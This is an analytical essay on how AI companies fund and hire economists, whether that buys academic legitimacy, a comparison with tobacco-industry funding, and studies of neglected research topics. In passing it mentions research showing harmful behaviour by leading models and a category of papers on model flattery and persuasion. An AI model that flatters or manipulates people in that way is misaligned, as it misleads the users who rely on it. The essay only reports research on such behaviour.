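Large grants also weaken one researcher's argument to Keynes that the sums are too small to sway a leading academic. The argument is convincing for a $70,000 project, which a Chicago or Berkeley professor could replace or do without. But a $30 million grant could pay a research centre's staff for years, and the centre's director would have good reason to want another.

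In late November 2026, the fund's web page, Anthropic's *Economic Futures*, listed research priorities but no grantees yet. OpenAI's August cohort is therefore the main set of new company awards to economists since the summer.

### Advisers and university partners

Anthropic had built ties with academic economists before it offered them grants. In April 2025, it appointed eight to an Economic Advisory Council (Anthropic, 2025), and it added two more in May. The council advises the company on AI's effects on jobs and growth, and on the agenda for the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. Its members included Tyler Cowen of George Mason University, Pascual Restrepo of Yale, and Silvana Tenreyro of the London School of Economics (LSE), who used to help set interest rates at the Bank of England.

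Two members also had editorial roles at leading journals, John List as an editor of the *Journal of Political Economy* and Ioana Marinescu as an associate editor of the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. An editor who advises Anthropic would have a conflict of interest when handling a paper that relied on Anthropic's data or criticised its forecasts, though these roles give Anthropic no say over either journal.

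Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia took no pay for serving on Anthropic's council, to maintain his independence as a researcher, according to *UVA Darden Professor to Help Assess AI's Economic Impact on New Council* (Hendrick, 2025). Anthropic did not mention pay for the other members when it announced the council.

Three of the ten members had posts at the University of Chicago, where Anthropic also has a partnership with the Becker Friedman Institute for Economics. Anthropic provides the institute's faculty economists with its business version of Claude, training in using it for research, and online workshops on Anthropic's own economic studies. It announced no cash payment. The in-kind support could contribute to many papers, because an economist may use Claude to write code or clean data for a study unrelated to AI. Few would think to mention this support in a paper, as with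 the free tools that OpenAI gives scientists.

Other universities buy the same tools. Stanford signed an enterprise agreement with Anthropic in the summer of 2026, according to The News International's *Stanford GSB dean admits 'I worry' about losing faculty to AI* (2026). Sarah Soule, dean of Stanford's Graduate School of Business, said this access was not enough for AI research and that such costs were rising. A university that pays for Claude owes Anthropic no gratitude, but it may come to depend on the product.

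Anthropic's partnership with the LSE centres on policy. They jointly chose researchers to present proposals at a symposium in November 2025, which Anthropic expected more than 100 people from government, universities and civil society to attend. Anthropic partnered with Georgetown University on a similar event in Washington that September. It offered participants travel, accommodation and a fee, and asked for short proposals that governments or other organisations could adopt within 18 months. Anthropic also opened its small grants and credits to researchers in the UK and the European Union.

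### Microsoft and Google

Microsoft's AI Economy Institute supports more researchers than OpenAI's Exchange does, but outsiders know less about the terms. Microsoft's *New cohort of AI Economy Institute Fellows to examine frontier AI firms* lists 23 people in the 2026 cohort, the Institute's third. At least 15 work outside the United States, at universities and institutes in countries including South Korea, Turkey and South Africa. Three were also in the second cohort.

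The Institute has received more than 800 responses to its calls for proposals since its launch. Its first two cohorts studied education and how people enter work, and the third is studying the companies that have gone furthest in adopting AI. Microsoft didn't disclose funding amounts in the announcement, so an outsider can't tell whether a fellow received enough money to hire a research team or little beyond a title and some meetings.

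Google supports both individual economists and institutions. Its visiting fellowships connect economists such as David Autor, a leading authority on how technology changes work, with Google's teams. The web page for its *AI & Economy Research Program* also features Diane Coyle of Cambridge and Michael Spence, a Nobel laureate and emeritus professor at Stanford. Google's *Bringing people together at AI for the Economy Forum* describes the fellows' output as original research and presents the programme as a way to give governments and companies the information they need.

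Google funds institutions through Google.org, its philanthropic arm. In April 2026, Google.org's head announced another $15 million for its Digital Futures Fund, which supports think tanks and academic institutions (Johnson, 2026, *Supporting new research on the impacts of AI*). Only part of this is likely to reach economists, because the fund also covers subjects such as security. Granted AI, a grants directory, puts the fund's total commitments at more than $35 million and reports that the fund chooses recipients mainly through invitation and nomination. If so, Google has more control over who is considered than OpenAI or Microsoft, which accept open applications.

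### How the sums compare

OpenAI's grants are ordinary in size. Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, offers early-career economists and graduate students up to $200,000 for experiments on AI in the workplace, according to its *Advancing quantitative social science research*. That is well above OpenAI's $115,000 for a year and four times the largest of Anthropic's 2025 awards. OpenAI's advantage in attracting good young economists is its data, since money alone would not lead them to choose OpenAI over Schmidt Sciences.

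Other foundations give on a similar scale. The Future of Life Institute's *University of Virginia* (2025) records a grant of $109,564 for Korinek's research on the economics of very advanced AI. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth, which funds work on inequality, announced AI grants to 12 scholars on five projects. These funders have interests too. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for tighter limits on AI, so a study it funds carries a potential conflict in the opposite direction from one funded by OpenAI.

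Public support is harder to compare because much of it comes through general science budgets. The Alignment Project's largest grants are £1 million, close to the smallest that Anthropic's fund will make. Anthropic's $200 million could have paid for 1,000 grants at Schmidt Sciences' maximum of $200,000.

Weak public funding makes company money more attractive. Stephen Casper, the Harvard professor who has vowed never to work for a big technology company, told Tiku he would be open to money from Anthropic or its rivals if it came through a third party. He gave the recent uncertainty over federal science funding as one reason.

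### Professors on leave

In 2026 the companies also began hiring some of the best-known economists in the field. In March Anthropic announced that Korinek would join its staff to lead a project on how very powerful AI could reshape the economy. Alexander Imas, a behavioural economist at the University of Chicago, announced on 8 May that he was joining Google DeepMind, according to Blockchain News' *Google DeepMind hires AGI economics director*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that could match people at most intellectual work. By late July Chad Jones, a Stanford economist known for his research on growth, had also joined Anthropic.

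All three are on leave from their universities, as is OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji of Duke. Leave terms vary by university. Stanford allows tenured professors two years of unpaid leave in every seven to work in the private sector, and longer leave for government service. During the leave, the university holds the job open, and the company pays the salary and decides what the economist works on and can publish.

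A professor on leave to work at an AI company is a company employee for most purposes that matter to a reader. Academic freedom protects what they publish as a professor, but it doesn't oblige Google or Anthropic to release a paper. Tiku reported that companies can pay more than universities and may also offer share options, which would give an economist a direct stake in the company's value.

Leave has one advantage for independence. An ordinary employee who resigns over the handling of a study risks their livelihood, whereas Jones or Imas could return to a secure and prestigious job. This should make them harder to pressure, though the public would benefit less if they had signed agreements that stopped them from explaining why they left.

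Outside the company, though, the university title stays in use and can make the economist look more independent than they are. In August 2026, Korinek's UVA Darden profile, *Anton Korinek*, still described him as a professor and faculty director of a university research initiative on the economics of advanced AI. In July, Jones joined a Federal Reserve task force on AI, and Anthropic said he was serving as an independent expert. Anthropic may well give him no instructions, but he works for a company with a large interest in how the central bank understands AI. In 2025, Korinek declined pay for the sake of his independence, so he evidently thought it mattered, and by that standard joining the staff was a significant change.

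Leave can also complicate grant decisions. Two of the 19 researchers in OpenAI's first cohort, Felix Tintelnot and Federico Huneeus, are at Duke, Chatterji's home university. Duke is a major research university, and their proposal may simply have been among the best. OpenAI's call for proposals had no rule on whether staff should step aside when colleagues from their own university apply.

People who follow the field disagree about whether the hires are a loss. Molly Kinder, the former Brookings researcher, told Tiku she was confident that the new recruits at Google and Anthropic would push for the release of more data, and noted that Anthropic had already shared data openly. But she also said that few experts have both deep knowledge and the public's trust, so it would be a loss if the recruits could no longer speak freely. Jack Clark, who heads Anthropic's internal think tank, has said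 its research is useful even when the findings about AI are negative.

Brad Carson, who chairs a political fund that receives money from Anthropic, told Tiku that former academics now working in the technology industry had sent him policy papers that their employers would not let them publish. He declined to name the companies, so nobody can check the claim or tell whether it concerns any of the four companies discussed here.

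Universities worry that the professors won't come back. Soule has said she is concerned about losing faculty, although Stanford's business school says links with industry complement its mission. Bharat Chandar, an economist at Stanford, and Kevin Frazier, at the University of Texas, watched friends and colleagues leave for the AI companies. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (2026), they warn that society could lose the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build.

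The best figures on how many researchers return to universities from companies cover AI researchers, and economists may behave differently. A 2026 NBER working paper followed about 42,000 AI researchers in the United States and found that roughly 70% of those who moved to companies were still at one five years later, according to the 爱范儿 article *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* ("AI is speeding up science and hollowing out universities", 2026). The article also reports that the top 1% of AI researchers in companies earn about $1.5 million more a year than their university counterparts.

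The 70% includes people who had resigned, so the share among those on leave could be lower. But Joey Gonzalez, a computer scientist at Berkeley, expects most of his colleagues on leave at AI companies to stay there, according to 张 in *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头* ("Top US professors leave in droves for AI giants such as OpenAI and Anthropic"). He thinks it is hard to give up that much computing power and return to a poorly equipped laboratory. Economists need less computing power, but they would have to give up the companies' usage data. Those who do return may still own shares in their former employer, and would need to declare them in any later paper on AI.

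## The argument that funding buys academic credibility

Critics of company funding don't have to claim that anyone bends a result. Many argue instead that a company gains academic legitimacy by supporting respected professors, because the public trusts a claim more when independent scholars appear to stand behind it. The argument has four steps:

1. People discount what a company says about its own products.
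2. A professor's name removes part of that discount.
3. The company can choose which professors to support.
4. The company therefore gains trust, even if every paper it pays for is sound.

People usually seem to discount companies' claims. In surveys by Barrios and colleagues, economists and the public both trusted a result less when its author had a conflict of interest. But some audiences may react differently. Stephen Casper told Tiku that, according to a friend who works on Capitol Hill, lawmakers prefer to talk to experts with some industry affiliation. This is second-hand but plausible, since insiders know things that outsiders don't. If it's true, a company wouldn't need a professor's help to persuade those lawmakers.

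How much a professor's name helps a company is also an empirical question, and the answer depends on what readers know about the professor's ties to it. If readers learn that OpenAI paid for a study, they may trust its author less rather than trust OpenAI more. The argument is therefore strongest for ties that readers can't easily see, such as a pooled fund that doesn't name its donors, or a university title an economist keeps using while on leave at a company.

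The claim that companies choose whom to support is documented for most of their own programmes, but it is weaker for pooled funds such as the Alignment Project.

The conclusion is troubling only if people extend their trust to claims the research never tested. A sound paper deserves trust, and so, up to a point, does a company that pays for honest tests of its own products. But a good study of how teachers use ChatGPT is no evidence that OpenAI's next model is safe.

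### Tobacco and the Grey Hoodie study

The tobacco industry made the best-documented attempt to spread trust in this way. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), first circulated in 2020, compares the industry's history with the conduct of large technology companies. Its title alludes to Project Whitecoat, a covert tobacco industry campaign. As part of it, Philip Morris looked for European scientists with no previous links to tobacco who might testify against rules on second-hand smoke.

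In 1954, after *Reader's Digest* publicized research linking smoking to lung cancer, American tobacco companies ran a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to cooperate closely with the people responsible for public health. They also set up a research committee, later called the Council for Tobacco Research. In the podcast episode *Mohamed Abdalla on Big Tech, Ethics-washing, and the Threat on Academic Integrity* (Future of Life Institute, 2020), Abdalla said that funding academics was the idea of the industry's public relations firm. The Council recruited distinguished scientists as advisers so that other academics would respect it.

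By 1986 the Council could say that the industry had spent more than $130 million on independent research, which had produced nearly 2,600 papers. Abdalla and Abdalla accept these figures and do not doubt that much of the research was good. But most of the Council's money went to subjects other than the health effects of smoking. Lawyers usually decided on grants, and they refused proposals that acknowledged that nicotine was addictive or that smoking was dangerous. In a 1990 Mississippi trial over the harm cigarettes had done, jurors saw a list of all the universities and medical schools that had received Council grants. The list could impress a jury even if every paper the grants funded was sound, although it had no bearing on whether cigarettes cause cancer.

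Abdalla and Abdalla found similar conduct in technology. Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM, Amazon and others founded the Partnership on AI in 2016 to study AI's effects on society, and recruited universities and civil liberties groups as members. Some of those members complained that they had no power in it, and that their association with it "practically ends up serving a legitimating function". Eric Schmidt, then a senior Google executive, cited a paper in a letter to Congress without mentioning that Google had funded it. Like its critics, Google has treated funding as a reason to doubt research. It objected to a critical report on its academic funding because Oracle, a competitor, financed the group that wrote it.

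In these examples, companies tried to use academics' credibility, or at least benefited from it. It is unclear how well this worked, because nobody measured whether the jurors in Mississippi or the members of Congress who received Schmidt's letter believed the companies more as a result.

### How the study counted funded faculty

Abdalla and Abdalla also tried to find out how common the ties were. For tenure-track computer science faculty at the University of Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, they checked published CVs and websites for any award or grant from 14 technology companies. These included Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Anthropic, which did not yet exist. If a professor had published too little information, they recorded the funding as unknown.

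| Group | Funded | Not funded | Unknown | Funded, as a share of known cases | Funded, as a share of everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All computer science faculty | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29% |
| Those working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36% |
| Those with a recent paper on AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39% |

The 58% figure for people who write about AI ethics matters most for the legitimacy argument, but it covers only the 33 professors whose funding is known. At one point Abdalla and Abdalla omit that limit and write that a majority of AI ethics faculty look to big technology companies for money. Their data don't establish this, because the true share could be anywhere from 39% to 71%, depending on how many of the 16 professors with unknown funding had company money.

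The table also gives little evidence that companies were courting ethicists in particular. Professors who wrote about AI ethics had received company money at the same rate as AI researchers in general. The simplest explanation is that technology companies fund people who work on AI, and some of those people also write about ethics.

A wider measure, which also counted graduate funding and any past job with one of the companies, gave much higher figures. It covered 84% of faculty whose history was known, and 32 of the 33 who had written on ethics. But it counts a summer internship 15 years ago the same as a grant that funds a whole laboratory. Mohamed Abdalla disclosed a past internship at Google, so the measure would have included him too.

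The two researchers also looked at opinion and perspective articles in *Nature* and *Science*. Ten of the 17 articles on the social effects of AI had at least one author with a past or present financial tie to one of the companies.

Abdalla and Abdalla warn against generalising from four elite universities, which attract more company money than most. They also did not test whether funded professors' writing differed from that of their colleagues, and their findings are not direct evidence about economists. The study is good evidence, however, that ties to technology companies were common in these departments by 2020, so a company could easily have found a respected academic to support.

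### How far the tobacco comparison holds

The comparison with tobacco is strongest when it concerns the companies' methods. In both industries, companies facing public criticism and the threat of regulation paid for real research by respected outsiders, then pointed to it as proof of responsibility. Abdalla and Abdalla also argue convincingly that peer review is not enough protection against a funder's influence. Computer scientists who read early drafts of their paper told them it was, but medicine had peer review throughout the tobacco years, and public health researchers did not regard it as a solution.

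The comparison is much weaker on intent. Historians know what tobacco companies wanted from their grants because lawsuits forced the companies to release internal documents. Abdalla and Abdalla have only some leaks from technology companies, and say they can't prove that these companies mean to influence academia. They also say they chose tobacco partly for the disgust it provokes, which made readers take conflicts of interest more seriously. That may be effective, but disgust at cigarette makers is not a reason to think worse of Google or OpenAI.

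The research differs too. The tobacco council turned down proposals that accepted that smoking was dangerous, whereas OpenAI has invited studies of job displacement and Anthropic's fellows have published evidence of harmful behaviour by leading models. AI also has large benefits, while there is little to say for cigarettes.

Two other differences make the AI case harder to deal with. By the mid-1950s there was already strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, so historians can tell that the industry's doubts were misleading. Nobody yet knows what AI will do to employment, so slanted research would be harder to recognise. Researchers could also study smokers without a tobacco company's permission, but much research on AI depends on access that only the companies can give. A rule against all contact would therefore hinder research more in AI than it did in public health.

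### The charge in 2026

Recent versions of the argument are mostly about economists. Tiku wrote in July that a company that hires a professor gets new expertise "that retains some of the authority of an outside expert". Brad Carson, whose political fund receives money from Anthropic, compared AI companies to Exxon, which he said would never let its employees write whatever they wanted about climate change.

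Keynes was less hostile in her August column. She described economists as followers of fashion who flocked to digital start-ups, then to Covid-19, and now to AI laboratories. Ben Golub, an academic and AI entrepreneur, told her that elite academics' attitude to the laboratories had changed suddenly this year, and that people now describe them as exceptionally good intellectual environments.

Keynes writes that a cynic might see the hiring as public relations, because a credible expert's analysis of exclusive data gets more press attention than an advertisement presented as news. Smaller companies provide some evidence for this. After Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, published an analysis of what businesses spend on AI, many start-ups asked him for advice on building their own economics teams. Keynes thinks the largest laboratories also hope to bring evidence into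 the debate about their technology. A researcher at Google described its agenda to her as part of the company's social responsibility.

Her main worry is that working so closely with companies will skew what economists study. She cites research on an earlier wave of technology, which found that European papers using data from online platforms focused disproportionately on consumers, at the expense of subjects such as workers' rights. According to Tax Research UK's *Who will fund the economic heretics* (2026), Stephen Kinsella of the University of Limerick has a similar concern and asks who will pay for dissenters when the institutions that fund economics have a large stake in AI. He doesn't allege censorship, and he thinks the questions AI funders neglect may eventually produce a revolt.

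*Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026), a July report on AI and work, is a useful test of the argument that funding buys credibility. The team classified 14.65 million interactions with Google's AI products over two weeks in April. Occupations in which people used the products covered about 88% of US employment, but in the median such occupation, people used them for only 21% of tasks. In complex office work, fewer than 10% of conversations were attempts to automate a task from start to finish. The team concluded that the data did not support claims that AI is about to displace white-collar workers on a massive scale.

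The data did not include paid use of Gemini through the API or Google's main products for businesses. Companies trying to replace whole jobs are more likely to use those than a consumer app, so the omission matters a great deal for this conclusion. Iscenko and colleagues acknowledge that professional use may be under-represented. Scott Strand told Axios that Google keeps no logs for the business products, so using them "just wasn't even an option for us".

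All 18 authors work for Google or Google DeepMind. They thank Diane Coyle of Cambridge and David Autor of MIT for their "contributions, guidance, and review" in a note on the first page. *Understanding the AI economy*, Google's announcement of the report, also credits both professors and lists their universities. The note doesn't mention that Autor is also a visiting fellow at Google. Google advertises the fellowship, but someone who read only the note would take Autor for an outside reviewer.

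Press coverage was less credulous than critics might expect. Hindustan Times' *Google Study Says AI Is Helping Workers, Not Replacing Them* (2026) repeated Google's conclusion in its headline but named Google as the source, and a picture caption said the stakes were high for Google's parent company. Axios' *Google* (2026) and TechInformed's *Google finds that Gemini is reaching majority of jobs* reported that the study excluded business products.

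Google got its conclusion into the news with its own name and data, without relying on Coyle or Autor, which suggests that academic endorsement matters less to journalists than the argument implies. It may matter more to economists and officials who open the report and recognise the names.

### The replies

Defenders of company funding often say that scholars protect their reputations. If respected economists refuse to put their names to weak work because they have reputations to lose, readers are right to trust the work they do sign. But an economist's reputation depends on their own papers, so protecting it gives them little reason to object when a company uses a list of its grantees to suggest that the company is responsible in general.

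The small size of the grants is a good reason to doubt that companies buy results, but it does little to rule out that they buy legitimacy. If small sums are enough to associate a company with famous universities, the company gets that association cheaply. The tobacco industry spent about $50,000 per paper on research, before adjusting for inflation, which is less than OpenAI's Exchange pays for a six-month project.

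Economists who work with the companies also disagree with one another. Keynes found that those at the labs have different views of how AI will develop. The companies' own studies differ too, and Axios noted that Anthropic reported more automation than Google did. This disagreement counts strongly against the idea that companies are paying for an agreed message.

The disagreement has a limited range, though. According to Keynes, the laboratories have mainly attracted economists who think AI is a turning point in history. Tiku reports that all three professors who recently joined Google and Anthropic had published work on the potential economic benefits of very advanced AI. An economist who expects AI to be about as important as the spreadsheet is less likely to want or get such a job. Readers who hear only from economists close to the companies could conclude that the only open question is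 whether AI's transformation of the economy will be good or bad.

The strongest objection to the tobacco comparison is that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within a few years. One economist pointed out to Keynes that Amodei has never promised that AI is bound to bring prosperity. Cigarette makers did not publicly warn that their products would cause lung cancer. If Anthropic wanted academics to reassure the public about jobs, Amodei's warnings would undermine that effort.

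### Whether warnings also serve a company

One reply is that alarming forecasts are good for business. A forecast that AI will soon do half of junior office work implies that employers will pay a great deal for AI. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that the most alarmed view of AI and jobs is popular among some technology executives and investors, and that many economists also take it seriously. Respected academics who study mass unemployment as a serious possibility may make the technology look more powerful, whatever they conclude.

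Warnings can also make a company seem honest. In July Anthropic launched an advertising campaign on the theme that it "invites hard questions". One commercial opens with a burning house and the voices of people asking whether they can trust AI and what work will mean if it takes almost all the jobs. Anthropic evidently thinks raising these fears will improve its image, or at least won't harm it.

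Pamela Mishkin, who used to lead OpenAI's economic research, gives the most specific version of this criticism. She told Tiku that AI companies sometimes focus more on a future "where every worker gets automated one day" than on other effects on labour. Employers may use AI to make jobs worse or to justify restructuring their workforce. These effects are less dramatic than mass unemployment, but employers and regulators could address them now.

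This argument can be taken too far. Amodei's warnings can hurt Anthropic, since they give lawmakers a reason to regulate it and the public a reason to dislike it. The Chinese financial news service Cailian Press (2026) reported in July that some AI companies had begun to talk less about job cuts and more about productivity as criticism grew, which suggests that alarm is not always profitable. People with no obvious reason to promote AI also expect serious disruption. *AI's Economic Reckoning* (Guggenheim, 2026) reports that Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist known for doubting large claims about AI and productivity, said 10% job displacement within a decade was likely.

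The criticism also can't be tested if critics treat every possible finding as self-serving, dismissing good news about jobs as reassurance and bad news as advertising. Critics can avoid this by saying in advance which findings a company would not want. Keynes suggests one such finding, that AI discourages people from investing in skills. A company-funded paper with that result would be better evidence of independence than another forecast of mass unemployment.

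## How grants and job offers influence what is studied

A field of research can mislead people even when every paper in it is honest. Funders choose which questions to pay for, and researchers, who are scarce, move towards those questions. Other questions get fewer studies or none. Peer review doesn't correct this, because referees judge only the papers submitted to them.

### An invented example

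Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 economists study AI and each writes one paper a year. Half study whether AI makes workers more productive, and half study whether it weakens workers' bargaining power. Suppose also that AI does both, so four-fifths of the productivity papers report good news and four-fifths of the bargaining papers report bad news.

An AI company then offers 30 grants for research on productivity. Each grant pays for an assistant, which allows the recipient to write two papers a year. The middle column of figures shows what happens if 20 economists switch from studying bargaining power to studying productivity. The last column shows what happens if 30 newcomers from other fields take the grants instead.

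| | Before the grants | 20 economists switch | 30 newcomers arrive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Papers on productivity | 50 | 100 | 110 |
| Papers on bargaining power | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| Share of all papers with good news | 50% | 66% | 61% |

When economists switch away from studying bargaining power, the share of papers reporting good news for workers rises from half to about two-thirds, even though nobody has altered a result. Readers who consider the two questions separately will still get both answers right, though with less evidence about bargaining power, but those who judge by the headlines overall will think that AI has become better for workers.

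The effect of company money depends heavily on whether it brings new researchers to the study of AI or only moves existing ones from one question to another. Bringing in new researchers does less damage. If they study productivity, research on bargaining power loses nothing, and everyone learns more about productivity. Any loss falls on the fields they left.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask economists to study

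OpenAI's call for proposals is mostly about how AI is affecting the economy, while Anthropic's research fund is mostly about how governments and employers could respond.

| Subject | OpenAI's ten core questions | Anthropic's five priorities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which occupations shrink or grow | Listed | Not listed |
| How employers redesign work around AI | Listed | Listed, with experiments inside companies |
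| Market concentration and dependence on platforms | Listed | Not listed |
| How to measure the value of AI | Listed | Not listed |
| Retraining and job placement | Not listed | Listed |
| Income support for people who lose work | Only access to benefits | Listed |
| Taxes on AI and ways to share its gains | Not listed | Listed |
| Publicly funded jobs | Not listed | Listed |

The design of OpenAI's programme partly explains its omissions. Projects can last a year at most, which is too short to test several years of income support. Applicants must also name the OpenAI usage data that would help answer their question, and an economist could learn little about job guarantees from those data.

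Anthropic left market structure out of the fund's priorities but kept it in its own research. Anthropic's (2026) agenda for the Anthropic Institute, its internal think tank, includes questions about how concentrated AI use is among firms and how that concentration affects markups (how far prices exceed costs) and workers' share of income. It also includes whether AI companies and governments could control how fast AI spreads through particular industries. Outsiders can work on these subjects as Anthropic fellows, with mentors from the Institute.

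An innocent explanation is that the fund exists to test interventions, and market concentration is hard to study in a randomised trial. But findings on concentration, or on the benefits of slower adoption, could lead governments to restrict AI companies. Such findings would be more persuasive coming from an independent economist than from Anthropic's staff.

In June 2026 Anthropic published an Economic Policy Framework with proposals for a range of economic scenarios. The fund will pay for tests of those proposals, as well as research on other open questions. The trials may show that a proposal fails, but the choice of which proposals to test can still influence policy. Suppose six policies might help displaced workers, and Anthropic pays for trials of only the three it suggested. Legislators who insist on evidence will then choose among those three, even if one of the others would have worked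 better.

The framework also includes policies that could hurt Anthropic's business. The fund's agenda includes research on taxing computing power, automation and tokens, the small units of text that companies use to measure how much customers use their models. A token tax would fall directly on what Anthropic sells. Anthropic also says that it welcomes ambitious proposals outside its priorities, although it is less likely to fund them. An economist could therefore apply to study market concentration, and the eventual list of grantees will show whether Anthropic funds such proposals.

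Keynes asked whether AI labs would support researchers who warn that AI discourages investment in skills as eagerly as they support optimists about entrepreneurship. The research questions that OpenAI and Anthropic have published leave room for pessimistic findings. OpenAI asks how AI changes what students choose to learn, and Anthropic asks how people will become experts if AI takes over junior tasks. It is harder to check whether the labs favor optimists when they choose proposals, because outsiders can see which proposals were funded but not which were rejected.

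Neither list includes copyright or employers' use of AI to monitor workers, although Anthropic's internal agenda includes questions about surveillance at work. These omissions fit Pamela Mishkin's complaint that AI companies focus too much on total automation and too little on jobs getting worse.

### Questions that suit the companies' data

The data AI companies offer also influence which questions researchers ask. Records of ChatGPT use are well suited to studying which tasks people bring to it and how often, but much less useful for predicting who will lose a job.

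Mishkin pushed to share such data when she worked at OpenAI. But she told Tiku that when policymakers approached her at an AI summit in India in February 2026, she had to explain that a worker's conversations with ChatGPT would give them only partial information. An employer may replace an outsourced worker with an AI agent before the worker ever uses ChatGPT.

OpenAI's first core question is which occupations are likely to face displacement, and it can answer this only in part with its own data. It partly makes up for this by favouring applicants with unusual data of their own. An economist with payroll records, for instance, could compare ChatGPT use with later job losses, while one without them is more likely to write about what people do with ChatGPT.

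Keynes cites a study of European platform research that shows how this can affect a literature. She doesn't name it, but her description closely matches work by Victo Silva, Iryna Susha, Jarno Hoekman and Koen Frenken, who examined 397 empirical studies of 57 labour platforms in Europe, including Uber. An earlier version, *Scraping for Answers*, appears in PlatWork-R's *Research Output* and covers questions about labour rights, safety, discrimination, earnings, privacy, sustainability and consumer welfare.

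A member of the team reports in a summary for Harvard Kennedy School that only 7% of the studies, about 28, relied on data the platforms provided. When platforms did share data, it tended to be for research on subjects such as consumer welfare and sustainability. Most research on pay, discrimination and working conditions used interviews, surveys, fieldwork or scraping (automatically collecting information from websites).

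These results are less alarming than Keynes's brief description suggests. The platforms may have tilted the research that used their data, but they didn't stop academics from studying workers, since 93% of the studies didn't use that data. Some of the tilt may reflect what researchers asked for. The main loss was in detail, because platforms still don't share most information about drivers' earnings after costs or how their software allocates work. They usually released their most detailed data under individual contracts, often to elite institutions, and other researchers could rarely repeat the analysis.

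Economists who study AI can also use surveys and interviews, or ask employers for their records. Journals may make this harder, because some accept certain kinds of company data only if the company has authorised their use. Brookings' *6 principles for independent research in a digital world* warns that this pushes research away from socially useful work.

### Neglected risks in AI safety research

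*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined what companies and universities have studied in AI safety. It collected 9,439 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) that appeared between January 2020 and March 2025. Each paper had an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities (Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford and the University of Washington).

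The team searched titles and abstracts for words such as "risk" and "alignment", then used an OpenAI model to check the matches. This left 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, which a model sorted into eight categories. The team split credit for each paper among its authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI.

Company research increasingly focused on alignment and testing models, mostly before release. Research on ethics and bias came mainly from universities. The team also searched the generative AI papers for terms linked to risks in everyday use, such as "misinformation" and "hallucinations" (false statements that a model presents as fact). Only 6% of university papers and 4% of company papers covered any of these risks.

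The percentages in this table are shares of each group's generative AI papers, after the adjustment for authorship.

| Area | University papers | Company papers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Finance | 36 (1.0%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| False statements and coding errors | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
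| Advertising and hiring | 16 (0.4%) | 5 (0.3%) |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 (0.4%) | 7 (0.5%) |
| Copyright | 3 (0.1%) | 2 (0.1%) |

A much smaller share of company papers than university papers were about misinformation and medicine, but twice the share were about false statements and coding errors. This is roughly the pattern commercial incentives would produce, because paying customers notice when a model invents a fact or writes broken code, while much of the harm from misinformation falls on people who aren't customers.

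Those incentives can't be the whole explanation, because universities neglected most of these areas too. Strauss and colleagues suggest two other causes. One is that outside researchers can't see the records of how deployed systems behave. The other is concern about existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy or permanently cripple humanity. This concern spread through the companies and later into university centres, and it drew attention to the models and away from the products built on them.

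The figures are rough because some rest on fewer than ten company papers and a keyword search can easily miss relevant work. The medical terms included "hospital" and "clinician", for example, so a paper that mentioned only patients might not have counted. The paper's text and tables also differ slightly, with 57 university papers on medicine in one place and 53 in another. Strauss, Moure and their co-authors work for the AI Disclosures Project, which gives them an intellectual stake in finding that companies reveal too little. Strauss (2026) listed the paper in a March 2026 CV as forthcoming in the journal *IEEE Access*, with minor revisions.

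A more important limit is that the study compares researchers by employer and doesn't record who funded them, so it can't show whether a grant from Google changes what a Stanford professor studies. Its coverage also ends in March 2025, before Anthropic offered grants for tests of how distressed users respond to long conversations with AI, one of the neglected subjects.

Companies may influence university research even without grants, because academics build on the papers they read. In this sample, company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers 22. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. That attention probably reflects both good work and the fame of the companies' products.

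### The pull of a future job

A grant mostly affects the people who apply for it, but the hope of a job can affect a whole department. Stephen Casper said, for example, that most people on his former floor at MIT had some idea of one day working for Anthropic. He doesn't think researchers can easily avoid the industry, and compared trying to being a fish that doesn't want to swim in water.

A doctoral student who wants to work at Anthropic might choose a project on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because Anthropic hires people with that skill, and pass over one on whether AI companies should pay for the harm their products do. This is a sensible career decision that requires no flattery of the company, and the interpretability paper may be excellent. But if most of the students on the floor decide the same way, few people will be left to study liability. Casper's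 account is one person's impression of one building, though, and nobody has measured how many projects students drop for this reason.

There is better evidence from finance, where credit rating analysts often leave for the investment banks whose products they rate. Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, followed 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's and 24,406 of their ratings of securitised products (bundles of loans sold to investors) from 2000 to 2009. Of the analysts, 27% later joined a prestigious investment bank that underwrote deals Moody's rated, and 13% joined one whose deals they had personally rated.

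Kempf measured accuracy by how much Moody's later corrected an analyst's ratings. A separate team at the agency made the corrections, so the analyst couldn't hide a mistake. Banks preferred accurate analysts. Those one standard deviation more accurate than their peers were 78% more likely to get a job at a prestigious bank, an increase of 5.5 percentage points.

Kempf tested whether the prospect of a job made analysts work harder by looking at times when their chances of being hired changed for reasons outside their control, such as a sudden rise in banks' demand for staff. A one-standard-deviation increase in those chances improved the accuracy of their ratings by 38% to 44%, so a ban on moving to banks could have made ratings less accurate.

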